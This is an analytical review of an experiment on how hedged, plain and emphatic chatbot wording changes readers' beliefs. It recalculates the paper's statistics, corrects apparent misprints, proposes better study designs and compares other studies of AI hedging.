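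These rates don't measure whether users were right to follow the model. Raees and Papangelis recommend measures that take correctness into account, such as how often people who start out wrong adopt correct advice, and how often people who start out right reject incorrect advice. A study can calculate both only if the model gives some right answers and some wrong ones. Wu and colleagues' factual answers were all correct, so their results can't show which tone leads people to accept errors.

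Weight of advice is closer to belief shift, because it also measures distance. It is the share of the distance to the advice that a person covers, as in Sah and colleagues' study. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give the formula in a form that keeps the direction of movement, where A is the first estimate, R the recommendation and B the second estimate:

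(B − A) / (R − A)

Dividing a reader's shift by their initial distance from the model's stance partly corrects for readers who start close to it and have little room to move closer, but it also magnifies slider noise. If the model's answer is "true" (100%) and a reader moves from 98% to 97%, the weight of advice is −0.5.

The formula also needs a numerical recommendation, which "It was Rio" doesn't supply. The values in the table treat the model's advice as 0% or 100%, which is reasonable for an emphatic answer but doubtful for a hedged one. If a hedged answer suggests that the London claim is 30% likely, a reader who drops from 70% to 30% has followed it completely. But that reader's weight of advice is only 0.57 if the advice is treated as 0%. A study that treats all three tones this way will make people seem to discount hedged advice even when they follow it completely.

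Researchers also tend to remove movement against the advice. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses absolute distances, so the second reader in the table gets a positive score for moving away. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* excludes final estimates that fall outside the range between the first estimate and the advice. This rule removed only 3% of its cases, but it would remove every deviation in Wu and colleagues' data.

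Setting negative values to zero is no safer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for datasets in which it must infer acceptance by comparing people who received AI advice with a control group. Even if the advice had no effect, chance would make some differences positive and others negative. Setting the negative ones to zero raises the average above zero, so the advice appears to have an effect.

Even in untrimmed data, a mean can hide how individuals moved. Love and colleagues note that studies typically find a mean weight of advice of about 0.3, which could mean that people always move 30% of the way to the advice, or that they ignore it 70% of the time and adopt it fully the rest. Similarly, an average belief shift of +15 might mean that everyone moved 15 points, or that 30% of readers moved 50 points and the others didn't move. Wu and colleagues' distributions have a second, smaller peak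 near +50, which they attribute to readers who changed sides, so anyone using the measure should plot the distribution as well as report the mean.

Self-rated influence is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Noels and colleagues treat ratings of how persuasive a message seems as indirect evidence, because people can find a message convincing without changing their own view. Love and colleagues cite studies in which people's stated trust in a machine didn't match how much they used its advice. Wu and colleagues' data contain a similar mismatch. How far readers moved differed by about 25 points depending on whether they thought the model agreed with them, but the influence they reported differed by only about 4 points.

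## The 2025 experiment with three levels of confidence

Before collecting data, Wu and colleagues registered a prediction that the more confident an answer sounds, the more it changes beliefs and the more influence readers report. They also predicted larger effects for factual claims than for opinions, and for detailed answers than for brief ones. The results supported the predictions about factual claims and detailed answers, but only partly supported the one about confidence, because plain answers had the highest averages.

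| Outcome | Hedged | Plain | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean belief shift toward the model | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Belief switches, compared with hedged | (baseline) | more likely | no reliable difference |
| Self-rated influence, 0–100 | 56.65 | 63.11 | 61.93 |
| Trials with deviation | 22.7% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| Trials with misperceived stance | 10.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |

The percentages in the last two rows are calculations from the paper's counts, because its text gives a wrong deviation rate for emphatic answers.

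The 2nd International Conference on Human-AI Interaction and Experience Design (HAXD'26) accepted the paper for presentation in Valencia. UCLouvain's *Call for papers* (2025) gives the conference dates as 9–12 June 2026.

### Participants and trials

Wu and colleagues recruited 320 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They dropped 6 who failed an attention check and 10 who got fewer than half of the fact-checking items right, which left 304. The model was always right about the facts, so anyone who was wrong after reading its answer had disagreed with it. If the accuracy rule applied to final answers, which the paper doesn't specify, it removed some of the people who resisted the model most. Ten people can't have changed the averages much, but a replication should use a rule that doesn't depend on agreement with the model.

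The remaining participants had a median age of 37, and 84.7% had at least a bachelor's degree. Almost all (97.5%) had some experience with language models, and 94.1% reported at least moderate trust in AI. The sample therefore contains few people who distrust AI, and they may react differently to an insistent chatbot.

To choose the sample size, Wu and colleagues ran simulations based on a 57-person pilot study. They assumed that greater confidence would multiply the odds of a reader switching to the model's side by about 2.2, and more detail by about 1.8. With 300 participants, they would have had a better than 80% chance of detecting effects of that size. They could easily have missed smaller effects on switching.

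Each of the 304 participants completed 25 trials, one of which was the attention check, leaving 7,296 scored trials in total. If the conditions were equally common, there were 2,432 scored trials per tone and 1,216 per combination of tone and detail. Participants played the role of a fact-checker or a member of a discussion board, and an introductory video told them that the messages came from an AI-based system.

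The 120 factual claims came from FAViQ, a dataset based on real search queries, and Wu and colleagues avoided claims that most people would know. The 120 opinions came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post controversial views and invite others to argue against them. In the opinion task, the model supported the reader's initial side in half of the trials and opposed it in the other half. In the fact-checking task, the model was always correct, so it agreed with readers only when their initial answer was right, which was 63.3% of the time. Readers did not know that the model was always correct, and they got no feedback. On top of $5.60, they could earn a $1.60 bonus for accuracy in fact-checking, but they had no such incentive in the opinion task.

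Participants read pre-written answers and could not ask their own questions or look anything up. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation because people who choose their own questions may respond differently. Participants also saw each answer only once and re-rated the claim immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the changes lasted or whether repeated exposure would add to them.

The authors also warn that early trials may have shaped how much participants trusted the later answers. Belief shift grew by 0.15 points per trial, or about 3.5 points from the first trial to the last. This increase is larger than the average difference in belief shift between emphatic and hedged answers, so if a study showed the tones in a fixed order, researchers could mistake growing trust for an effect of wording.

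### Movement toward the model

On average, plain answers moved readers 5.0 points further than hedged answers did, and emphatic answers moved them 2.6 points further than hedged ones. Wu and colleagues also estimated these differences with a mixed-effects regression, a statistical model that here accounted for some people being easier to persuade and some claims being easier to argue for. It also adjusted for the task, the strength of the reader's initial belief, whether the reader thought the model agreed with them, and the trial number. The estimated advantage over hedged answers was 5.84 points for plain answers and 3.42 for emphatic ones, each with a standard error of 1.16. The regression did not directly compare plain and emphatic answers.

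These coefficients describe the effect of tone in brief answers, not its average effect over brief and detailed answers, because the regression lets the effect of tone depend on detail and uses brief answers as the reference level. *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018), a statistics tutorial, explains that in such a model, the coefficient for one factor describes its effect at the reference level of the other. In its example, one group averages 10 in the reference condition and 20 in the other condition, while a second group averages 10 and 40. The coefficient for group is 0 because the groups are equal in the reference condition, although their overall averages differ by 10.

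The 5.84 points are therefore the estimated advantage of plain over hedged wording in brief answers. Calculating the same advantage for detailed answers would require the interaction coefficient, which Wu and colleagues describe only as not significant. The simple difference of 5.0 points covers both lengths, so it is the better figure for the overall effect.

Plain answers multiplied the odds that a reader would switch beliefs by about 2.1 compared with brief hedged answers, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 3.0 (log-odds coefficient 0.76, standard error 0.18). If a reader had a 40% chance of switching after a brief hedged answer, a plain one would raise it to about 59%.

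Readers did not switch sides significantly more or less often after emphatic answers than after hedged ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that emphatic language can make people more or less sure but is less likely to change which side they are on. A simpler explanation could also be that switching is a less sensitive measure. Very few readers switched when they thought the model agreed with them, so the data useful for detecting an effect on switching came mainly from the roughly 43% of trials in which the model opposed their initial side. If the standard error for emphatic answers was also about 0.18, the estimated odds of switching could have been as much as 40% higher for emphatic answers than for hedged ones without the difference being significant.

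When readers rated how much an answer had influenced them, they gave plain answers an average of 6.5 points more than hedged ones, and emphatic answers 5.3 points more. The regression coefficients are in the opposite order, with 3.50 for plain answers and 6.02 for emphatic ones. Both could be correct, because the coefficients describe only brief answers, and added detail may have raised the ratings of plain answers much more than those of emphatic ones. The paper may also have the two coefficients the wrong way round. The averages are consistent with each other, since averaging the scores over tones, tasks or levels of detail gives 60.56 each time. They support the conclusion that readers felt less influenced by hedged answers, but they don't show a clear difference between plain and emphatic ones.

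### Tone compared with other influences

The effect of tone is easier to judge next to the effects of detail, task and initial belief.

| Comparison | Belief shift | Odds of switching | Self-rated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instead of hedged | +5.0 | × 2.1 | +6.5 |
| Emphatic instead of hedged | +2.6 | no reliable difference | +5.3 |
| Detailed instead of brief | about +3.1 | × 2.4 | +2.9 |
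| Factual claim instead of opinion | +4.5 | × 4.6 | +12.1 |
| Weaker initial belief | +3.1 | × 2.4 | +10.6 |

The odds and the last row come from the regressions, and the other figures are differences between averages. The odds for detail apply to hedged answers, the reference level for tone. The coefficients for initial belief are probably per standard deviation. They can't be per point on the slider, because 10.6 points of influence per point of belief strength would soon exceed the 100-point scale.

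The shift for detail has to be worked out, because the paper prints the same average, 11.6, for brief and detailed answers. This must be a misprint, as the regression found a clear advantage for detail (3.72 points, standard error 1.16). The average over all trials is about 13.1, whether one calculates it from the three tones or from the two tasks (15.4 for facts and 10.9 for opinions). If brief answers averaged 11.6, detailed ones must have averaged

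2 × 13.1 − 11.6 = 14.6,

or 14.7 without intermediate rounding.

Replacing a hedged answer with a plain one changed only a few words, but it moved readers about as much as changing the task from opinions to facts, and somewhat more than adding citations and statistics.

The task effect is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues emphasize that facts, unlike opinions, can be checked. But in this experiment, readers also had a financial reason to get the facts right, and the model always gave them the correct answer. Any of these differences could have made readers more willing to follow the model on facts.

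The share of readers who agreed with the model rose by similar amounts in the two tasks, from 63.3% to 80.0% for facts and from 50.0% to 65.2% for opinions. Fewer readers initially disagreed with the model about facts, so the net gain was a larger proportion of that group, 46% compared with 30% for opinions.

Tone also mattered more when readers' initial beliefs were weaker. Wu and colleagues divided the trials by whether the first rating was more than 25 points from the middle of the scale. Readers with weaker beliefs moved further, and plain answers moved them most. This is evidence against the idea that emphatic answers work best on undecided readers and backfire only on those with strong views.

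### The corrected deviation rates

Readers moved against the model's stance in 1,407 trials (19.3%). The paper gives a count for each combination of tone and detail, and dividing each count by the number of trials gives the rate.

| | Hedged | Plain | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answers (1,216 trials per tone) | 279 (22.9%) | 227 (18.7%) | 201 (16.5%) |
| Detailed answers (1,216 trials per tone) | 274 (22.5%) | 202 (16.6%) | 224 (18.4%) |
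| All answers (2,432 trials per tone) | 553 (22.7%) | 429 (17.6%) | 425 (17.5%) |

Wu and colleagues print different percentages beside these counts because they calculate each one as a share of all deviations. Of the 1,407 deviations, 553 (39.3%) followed a hedged answer. This is not the share of hedged answers after which readers deviated, although Wu and colleagues call it a deviation rate in the accompanying text.

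A more serious error concerns emphatic answers. The text gives deviation rates of 22.7% for hedged answers and 17.6% for plain ones, which match the counts, but 45.1% for emphatic ones. That would require

0.451 × 2,432 ≈ 1,097 deviations,

when the table has 425. It would also raise the overall rate to

(553 + 429 + 1,097) / 7,296 = 28.5%,

instead of the reported 19.3%. The correct figure for emphatic answers is 425 / 2,432 = 17.5%.

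The text also states that plain answers were more likely than hedged ones to cause deviation, with a coefficient of 0.76 and a standard error of 0.18. The counts show the opposite. The odds of deviation were 429 to 2,003 after plain answers and 553 to 1,879 after hedged ones, so

(429 / 2,003) / (553 / 1,879) ≈ 0.73.

The logarithm of 0.73 is about −0.3, so the real coefficient was probably negative. The printed coefficient, its standard error and most of the surrounding wording are identical to those for belief switches, so the passage looks like an accidental copy of that result. In their discussion, Wu and colleagues correctly say that deviation was more common after hedged answers.

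These corrections matter to anyone citing the experiment as evidence of a backlash against overconfident chatbots. Readers deviated from emphatic answers at practically the same rate as from plain ones, not almost half of the time, as the incorrect figure of 45.1% would mean. The clear difference is between hedged answers and the other two tones. The rates for hedged and plain answers differ by 5.1 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 2.8 to 7.4 if one treats every trial as independent.

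The other results imply that readers switched away from the model's side in only about a quarter of deviations, although Wu and colleagues describe deviations as cases where people changed their stance in the opposite direction to the AI's. Readers switched to the model's side in 21.0% of trials, but the share of readers on its side rose by only about 16 points, averaged over the two tasks, so readers must have switched away from it in about 5% of trials. In the remaining deviations, which made up about 14% of trials, readers stayed on the same side and became less sure that the model was right or surer that it was wrong.

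Some of this movement would have happened without any answer from the model. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, had people rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rate them again three weeks later. Some participants saw a correction after each first rating, and the others saw none. In the first experiment, with 388 people, belief in a false claim rose by at least two points in 12.7% of cases with a correction and 24.0% of cases without one. Without the uncorrected group for comparison, the rises after corrections could have looked like a backlash. A second experiment, with 532 people, had similar results.

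Increases in belief after a correction were most common for claims that people in the control group rated inconsistently. Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency could come from measurement error or from people not having a settled view. The second explanation may also apply to the chatbot experiment, where readers with weaker initial beliefs were more likely to deviate. However, the rates from the correction study can't be applied to the chatbot experiment. Wu and colleagues had readers re-rate claims almost immediately, with their first rating still visible, so random changes should have been less common than over three weeks. On the other hand, they counted even a one-point change as deviation.

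### Readers who mistook the model's side

When asked which side the model had taken, participants gave the wrong answer in 712 trials (9.8%). They then moved against its actual stance 75% of the time, compared with 13% when they had identified its side correctly. Misperceived stance therefore accounts for a large share of deviations:

712 × 0.75 = 534
534 / 1,407 ≈ 38%

Nearly all of these readers moved toward the side they thought the model had taken. When Wu and colleagues rescored the trials by perceived stance, 12.2% of them, or about 890, still counted as deviation. In 873 of those (1,407 − 534), the reader had identified the model's side correctly. That leaves about 17 trials in which the reader mistook the model's side and moved against the side they thought it had taken.

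The rescoring also increased reinforcement from 28.7% of all trials to 32.6%, a rise equal to more than half of the total reduction in deviation. In these added trials, readers thought the model supported their view and became surer of it, when the model had actually argued against them.

Some of the 712 cases may not be real misunderstandings. In the fact-checking task, readers who understood the model's answer but thought it was wrong might have given their own opinion of the claim when asked which side the model took. They would be counted as having misperceived its stance, and any movement against the model would be wrongly attributed to misunderstanding. The 38% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how much deviation came from misreading.

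Readers did not mistake the model's side reliably more often after hedged answers. The errors occurred in 246 hedged trials, 218 plain ones and 248 emphatic ones, and the regression showed no reliable effect of tone or detail. This eases the concern that phrases such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer" left readers with no position to move toward. Some concern remains because the question offered only two options, so a reader who saw no position had an even chance of guessing correctly.

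Misperception also explains little of the extra deviation after hedged answers. Compared with plain answers, hedged ones had 28 more cases of misperceived stance and 124 more deviations. Mistaking the side raised the chance of deviation by 62 percentage points (75% minus 13%), so the additional mistakes account for about

28 × 0.62 ≈ 17

of the 124 deviations. Compared with emphatic answers, hedged ones had 128 more deviations but two fewer cases of misperceived stance, so misperception can't explain any of that gap.

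Most of the additional deviation must therefore have come from readers who knew the model's stance. Wu and colleagues suggest that expressions of uncertainty erode trust and lead people to reject the answer. But readers may also have trusted the model and adjusted their beliefs to reflect the doubt in its wording.

If people were adjusting to the stated doubt, the extra cases of deviation should come mainly from readers who already agreed with the model and then lost some confidence. If hedging made people reject the answer, readers who disagreed should also have become surer of their own view more often. The paper does not separate these groups by tone, but its supplementary material includes the data needed to do so.

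## Testing for a peak at the plain answer

Wu and colleagues report average shifts of 10.6 points after hedged answers, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. These averages alone don't establish a peak at the plain answer, because plain answers would have the highest average in about a third of experiments even if tone made no difference. The claim that emphatic answers persuade less than plain ones depends on the 2.4-point gap between their averages. Wu and colleagues report no test of that gap, but their printed numbers allow an approximate one.

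### Two steps in opposite directions

A peak at the plain answer requires both of these to be true:

plain − hedged > 0
emphatic − plain < 0

A peak at the plain answer requires both a rise from hedged to plain wording and a fall from plain to emphatic wording, so the claim is only as strong as the weaker of the two results.

Many researchers use a shortcut. They fit a curve with a squared term and look for a peak or a trough by checking whether that term is significant. With three evenly spaced levels, this amounts to asking whether the middle average is higher than the mean of the other two:

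plain − (hedged + emphatic) / 2

If the averages were 10, 15 and 15, the middle one would exceed the mean of the outer two by 15 − 12.5 = 2.5. That difference would be significant in a large enough study, even though the averages never fall, so the shortcut can mistake a plateau for a peak. Simonsohn (2017) criticises it for this kind of error in *Two-lines*. The abstract of the journal article, *Two Lines*, gives the example of y = log(x), which the squared-term test can classify as U-shaped even though it never turns down. Simonsohn instead fits one line to the low values of x and another to the high values, and checks that their slopes have opposite signs. *With or Without U?* also describes the usual test as flawed and derives a different one for U-shaped relationships.

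### Why comparisons with hedged answers are not enough

Wu and colleagues found that readers switched sides significantly more often after plain answers than after hedged ones, but found no significant difference between emphatic and hedged answers. They took this to suggest that "overconfidence may reduce persuasive impact". But both comparisons are with hedged answers, and finding that one effect is significant and the other is not does not show that the two effects differ. Gelman and Stern (2006) describe this mistake in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

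A post on Gelman's blog, *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, gives a worked example. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is no bigger than its own standard error. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of

√(10² + 10²) = 14.1,

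which gives a z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) of only 1.1. A difference has to reach about 2 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so chance could easily explain this one.

### Recalculating the fall in belief shift

Wu and colleagues estimate that plain answers shifted beliefs 5.84 points more than hedged answers did, and that emphatic answers shifted them 3.42 points more, each with a standard error of 1.16. The estimated fall from plain to emphatic answers is therefore 2.42 points. They don't report its standard error, but it is easy to work out from the design.

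Each participant read four scored answers in each combination of tone and detail, so the three tones have equal amounts of data. Let v be the error variance of the average for one tone. Errors in the separate averages are roughly independent once the regression has allowed for differences between people and between claims, so the variance of a difference between two tones is v + v:

variance of (plain − hedged) = 2v = 1.16²
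variance of (plain − emphatic) = 2v = 1.16²

The standard error of the fall is therefore also about 1.16. This gives z = 2.42 / 1.16 ≈ 2.1 and p ≈ 0.04, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 4.7 points.

The blog post's formula, which would give a standard error of 1.64 and a p-value of about 0.14, is wrong for comparing the two coefficients because it is for independent estimates and these share a baseline. If the hedged average happens to be too low, both coefficients are too high by the same amount, and subtracting one from the other removes the error. A statistics article in *The Psychologist* likewise explains that the interval for a difference depends on how strongly the two effects are correlated.

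A p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence for a result that nobody predicted. Wu and colleagues measured three outcomes, which gave them several chances to find something. The simplest correction for this is to multiply the p-value by three, which raises it to about 0.11.

However, this calculation uses only half of the data, because the regression's tone coefficients describe brief answers only. The raw averages cover both lengths and show almost the same fall, 15.6 − 13.2 = 2.4 points. With twice as many trials, the standard error shrinks to about

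1.16 / √2 = 0.82,

so z is about 2.9 and p about 0.003, or 0.01 after the same correction. This is slightly optimistic, since raw averages are noisier than adjusted ones. Wu and colleagues could get the exact figure by recoding detail so that its two levels sum to zero. As *Using R formulae to test for main effects* (2014) explains, the coefficients for tone then describe its average effect over both levels of detail.

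These standard errors may also be too small. The regression allows some readers to move further than others overall, but assumes that tone affects them all equally. If the difference between plain and emphatic answers varies from reader to reader, the true uncertainty is larger. For brief answers, p would rise above 0.05 if that difference had a standard deviation of about 8 or 9 points across readers. With both lengths combined, the standard deviation would have to be about 17 points, which seems large for an average difference of 2.4. The difference could also vary from claim to claim.

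The results are therefore moderate evidence that the average belief shift is lower after emphatic answers than after plain ones. Deviation was about equally common after both, so the lower average must come mainly from fewer or smaller movements toward the model, unless the movements against it were larger.

### Switching and self-rated influence

Wu and colleagues don't print the emphatic coefficient for belief switches, so only a rough test is possible from the text. If the odds of switching were at most about 40% higher after emphatic answers than after hedged ones, the emphatic coefficient was at most 0.35 in log-odds. The plain coefficient is 0.76, so the fall from plain to emphatic was at least 0.41. By the same reasoning as before, its standard error is about 0.18, so z is at least 2.3. Wu and colleagues' argument doesn't justify their conclusion about switching, but the conclusion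 may be right, at least for brief answers. Anyone with the supplementary data could settle this by rerunning the regression with plain answers as the baseline.

For self-rated influence, the printed coefficients put emphatic answers 2.52 points above plain ones for brief answers (6.02 against 3.50), while the averages over both lengths put plain answers 1.18 points ahead (63.11 against 61.93). Both can be true only if plain answers were ahead by

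2 × 1.18 + 2.52 = 4.88 points

among detailed answers. The gap would then change by 7.4 points between brief and detailed answers. With a standard error of about 1.6, that would be an extremely clear interaction, but Wu and colleagues mention none for this outcome. If they accidentally exchanged the two coefficients, the gap changes by only 2.7 points, which chance could explain. An exchange therefore seems the likelier explanation.

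| Outcome | Answers | Plain minus emphatic | Approximate standard error | z | p, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift | brief | 2.42 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| Belief shift | all | 2.4 | 0.82 | 2.9 | 0.003 |
| Belief switch (log-odds) | brief | at least 0.41 | 0.18 | at least 2.3 | at most 0.02 |
| Self-rated influence, as printed | brief | −2.52 | 1.11 | −2.3 | 0.02 |
| Self-rated influence | all | 1.18 | 0.78 | 1.5 | 0.13 |

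Even if the coefficients were exchanged, the overall difference in self-rated influence is too small to count as a fall.

### A prediction of a steady rise

Wu and colleagues had predicted a steady rise, so the fall was unexpected. They could have noticed an unexpected pattern in many places: three outcomes, two lengths, two tasks, and readers with strong or weak initial beliefs. *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* recommends choosing comparisons before seeing the averages, which rules out selecting a pattern because it stood out in the results.

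Wu and colleagues registered the outcomes and the regression in advance and had no reason to steer the analysis toward a result that contradicted their hypothesis, so they are unlikely to have searched for the fall deliberately. But they didn't predict it, so a one-sided test, which would halve the p-values above, would not be appropriate.

### Controlling for an answer given after the treatment

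The regressions for all three outcomes adjust for whether readers thought the model agreed with them. Readers reported the model's side only after seeing its answer, so the wording could have affected their reports. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) explains why such adjustments are risky. Randomization makes the groups comparable, but adjusting for something the treatment changed can make them different again, and the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction.

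They demonstrated this with an experiment that closely resembles the chatbot case. They showed 1,234 people a biography of a Colorado judge, and some versions mentioned that Donald Trump might nominate her to the US Supreme Court. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. After the biography, they asked participants how far the judge's ideology was from their own. When they adjusted for the answers, the effect shrank to 0.057 and was no longer significant. Among people who saw her as ideologically close, the effect was positive (0.257).

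The reversal came from comparing different kinds of people. Those who read about Trump saw the judge as more conservative, so the ones who still felt close to her were more conservative themselves. Tone could create a similar problem. If emphatic wording leads careless readers to think the model agrees with them, the readers who correctly see that an emphatic answer contradicts them would be more careful, on average, than those who see the same in a plain answer. A difference in how often the two groups switch might reflect their carefulness.

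Tone had no significant effect on how often readers mistook the model's side, which Wu and colleagues could cite in their defense. But Montgomery and colleagues warn that a non-significant test can't establish that the effect is exactly zero. Even if readers made equal numbers of mistakes under each tone, different kinds of readers could have made them.

For belief shift, a better reply is that the raw averages fall by 2.4 points without any adjustment, so the control variable can't have created the fall. The printed text doesn't allow the same check for switching, which is also more sensitive to the adjustment because readers who thought the model agreed with them almost never switched.

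Avoiding this bias can create another, because asking a question before the treatment can change how people respond to the treatment. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off. Wu and colleagues don't need another question, because they already know each reader's first rating and the model's actual stance. They could use these to adjust for actual agreement, which the wording can't affect.

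### Excluding people who got too many facts wrong

Wu and colleagues excluded ten people for low fact-checking accuracy, and these people may have been unusually resistant to the model. If they resisted emphatic answers in particular, excluding them makes the fall look smaller than it was. If they mainly resisted hedged answers, excluding them makes the rise look smaller than it was.

Wu and colleagues could reply that every participant saw all three tones. Dropping a person removes equal numbers of hedged, plain and emphatic trials, so it can't unbalance the tones as it could in an experiment that shows each person only one. The effect is also likely to be small, because the excluded people would need to have moved about 29 points further after emphatic answers than after plain ones to shrink the overall 2.4-point fall to 1.4 points. Still, reporting the results with and without these people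 would be simple and would remove the doubt.

### A better design

Analysts can test both steps directly with what the tutorial on contrasts calls repeated contrasts, which compare each level with the next. In the statistics program R, the function contr.sdif sets these up. R orders categories alphabetically by default, so a researcher who labels the tones "low", "medium" and "high" has to set the order by hand. Otherwise "high" comes first, and the function compares low with high and medium with low, but not medium with high. A registered plan should name one main outcome and state that a peak requires a significant rise followed by a significant fall.

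Testing more levels of confidence would show where persuasion starts to fall and might help explain why. A study could use a strong hedge, a mild hedge, no marker, a mild certainty marker and a strong one, with separate raters judging how confident each text sounds. If persuasion drops as soon as any certainty marker appears, the marker itself is probably the problem, but if it drops only with the strongest wording, the amount of insistence matters more. The ratings would also allow Simonsohn's two-line test, with one line fitted to texts that sound less confident than the plain answer and another to texts that sound more confident.

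Some trials should show no answer before the second rating, so that the fall can be compared with the model's real influence. If people drifted 3 points toward the model's stance without seeing an answer, plain answers with an average shift of 15.6 points would have caused only 12.6 points of that shift. A fall of 2.4 points would then be 19% of the plain answers' effect instead of 15%. The attention check should come before the first answer, as Montgomery and colleagues advise, so that tone can't affect who passes it.

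Wu and colleagues chose their sample size by simulating belief switches, and not to detect a fall in belief shift. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of d points at the 5% level, the number of participants needed is roughly

N = (2.8 / d)² × (2σ² / m + τ²).

Here m is the number of trials per tone for each person, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one trial, and τ is the standard deviation of the fall across people. The printed standard error of 1.16, with 1,216 trials per tone, implies that σ is about 28.6. Wu and colleagues published no estimate of τ, so the table compares τ = 0 with a guess of τ = 8 points. It assumes 24 scored trials per person, split equally between the tones.

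| Number of tones | Fall to detect | Participants if τ = 0 | Participants if τ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 points | 280 | 370 |
| 3 | 1.2 points | 1,110 | 1,460 |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 460 | 550 |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 1,860 | 2,200 |

Planning for the smaller fall is safer, because effects that researchers notice only after seeing the data often shrink when someone repeats the study. No-answer trials would be in addition to the 24. Giving each person more trials reduces the number of participants needed, but only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce differences between people.

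## Hedged against plain answers in other studies

Wu and colleagues found stronger evidence that persuasion rises from hedged to plain answers than that it falls from plain to emphatic ones. Other experiments also compared hedged with plain answers, but most recorded whether people gave the same answer as the model, not how far their beliefs moved. Those experiments can show that hedging weakens an answer's influence, but not whether it moves some readers away from the model's stance.

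### Hedges on half of the answers

In an early test, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But*) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer from memory. One group of 114 worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Of these, 104 people saw only plain answers. For 92, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for 94, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The hedges were assigned at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

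People who saw only plain answers agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time. Agreement was significantly lower among people who saw first-person hedges (74.8%), but not among those who saw impersonal hedges (77.6%). Since the AI was wrong half of the time, agreeing less could improve accuracy. Accuracy was 63.9% with plain answers only, 67.9% with impersonal hedges and 72.8% with first-person hedges, and again only the first-person group differed significantly from the plain one. People without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%.

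Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy when they compared the two hedged groups directly, though they conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects. The group figures also combine hedged and plain answers, and the results change when these are analyzed separately.

| What people saw | Agreed, all questions | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
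|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 58.4% | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| Plain answer, no hedges elsewhere | 80.9% | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| Plain answer, first-person group | 79.5% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| Hedged answer, first-person group | 73.4% | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Plain answer, impersonal group | 84.7% | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Hedged answer, impersonal group | 70.9% | 83.1% | 52.0% |

(The figures come from separate regressions, so the last two columns don't average exactly to the first. For people without AI, "agreed" means that they gave the same answer as the AI.)

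A hedge lowered agreement by 13.8 points in the impersonal group, a significant drop, and by 6.1 points in the first-person group, which was not significant. The first-person group's advantage came partly from unhedged answers, where its members accepted 56.4% of the wrong ones, compared with 67.0% among people who never saw a hedge. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made the first-person group warier of the rest, although Kim and colleagues did not plan this breakdown in advance and chance may have produced some of the gap.

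In Kim and colleagues' impersonal group, agreement with plain answers was 84.7%, about 4 points higher than among people who saw only plain answers. If hedges make the plain answers around them seem surer by contrast, an experiment that mixes tones will exaggerate the difference in effect between hedged and plain answers. This could apply to Wu and colleagues' experiment, in which every reader saw all three tones.

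Hedged answers still moved people toward the AI's answer on average. Agreement with the AI's answer was 12 to 15 points higher than among people who worked without AI, and a hedged wrong answer led more people to answer incorrectly than no AI answer did. The comparison is imperfect because people without AI nearly always searched the internet, so their answers don't show what they believed before looking anything up.

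In the hedged texts, the hedge also replaced the "Yes" or "No" that opened each plain answer, so readers lost the clearest statement of the AI's stance as well as its confidence. A replication could use "I'm not sure, but yes" to keep the stance equally explicit.

### Later experiments

*Critical or Compliant?* has more participants but tests a milder contrast, because its neutral wording includes weak hedges such as "likely". Each of 800 people read one model-written explanation of a moral judgment. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the verdict averaged 3.70 after hedged explanations and 3.85 after neutral ones. Trust averaged 2.56 after hedged explanations and 2.70 after neutral ones. Tone had no significant effect on either rating. The small differences are in the same direction as those Kim and colleagues found, but the 95% intervals extend about 0.2 points either side of each average,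 so the data are consistent with either a modest effect or none. People may rely less on a model's confidence when they can consult their own moral views.

In an experiment from Hong Kong Baptist University, *Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction* (Chen, Zhang and Cao, 2025), 547 people chatted with a language model about genetically modified organisms. The model expressed high or low uncertainty and spoke as a journalist, a scientist or an ordinary internet user, or without an assigned role. High uncertainty lowered people's trust in both the information and its source. It also made them see more risk and less benefit in the technology, yet they had longer conversations with more turns. The model's role had no significant effect on trust or on perceived risks and benefits.

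Chen and colleagues interpret the longer conversations as a search for more information. If they are right, a hedge that weakens the first answer might lead a user to ask for evidence that then persuades them. An experiment with one fixed answer can't capture this. The effect on perceived risk may also be hard to interpret, because doubt about whether a technology is safe can be a reason to worry about it. Readers may therefore grow more negative about the technology without thinking less of the model.

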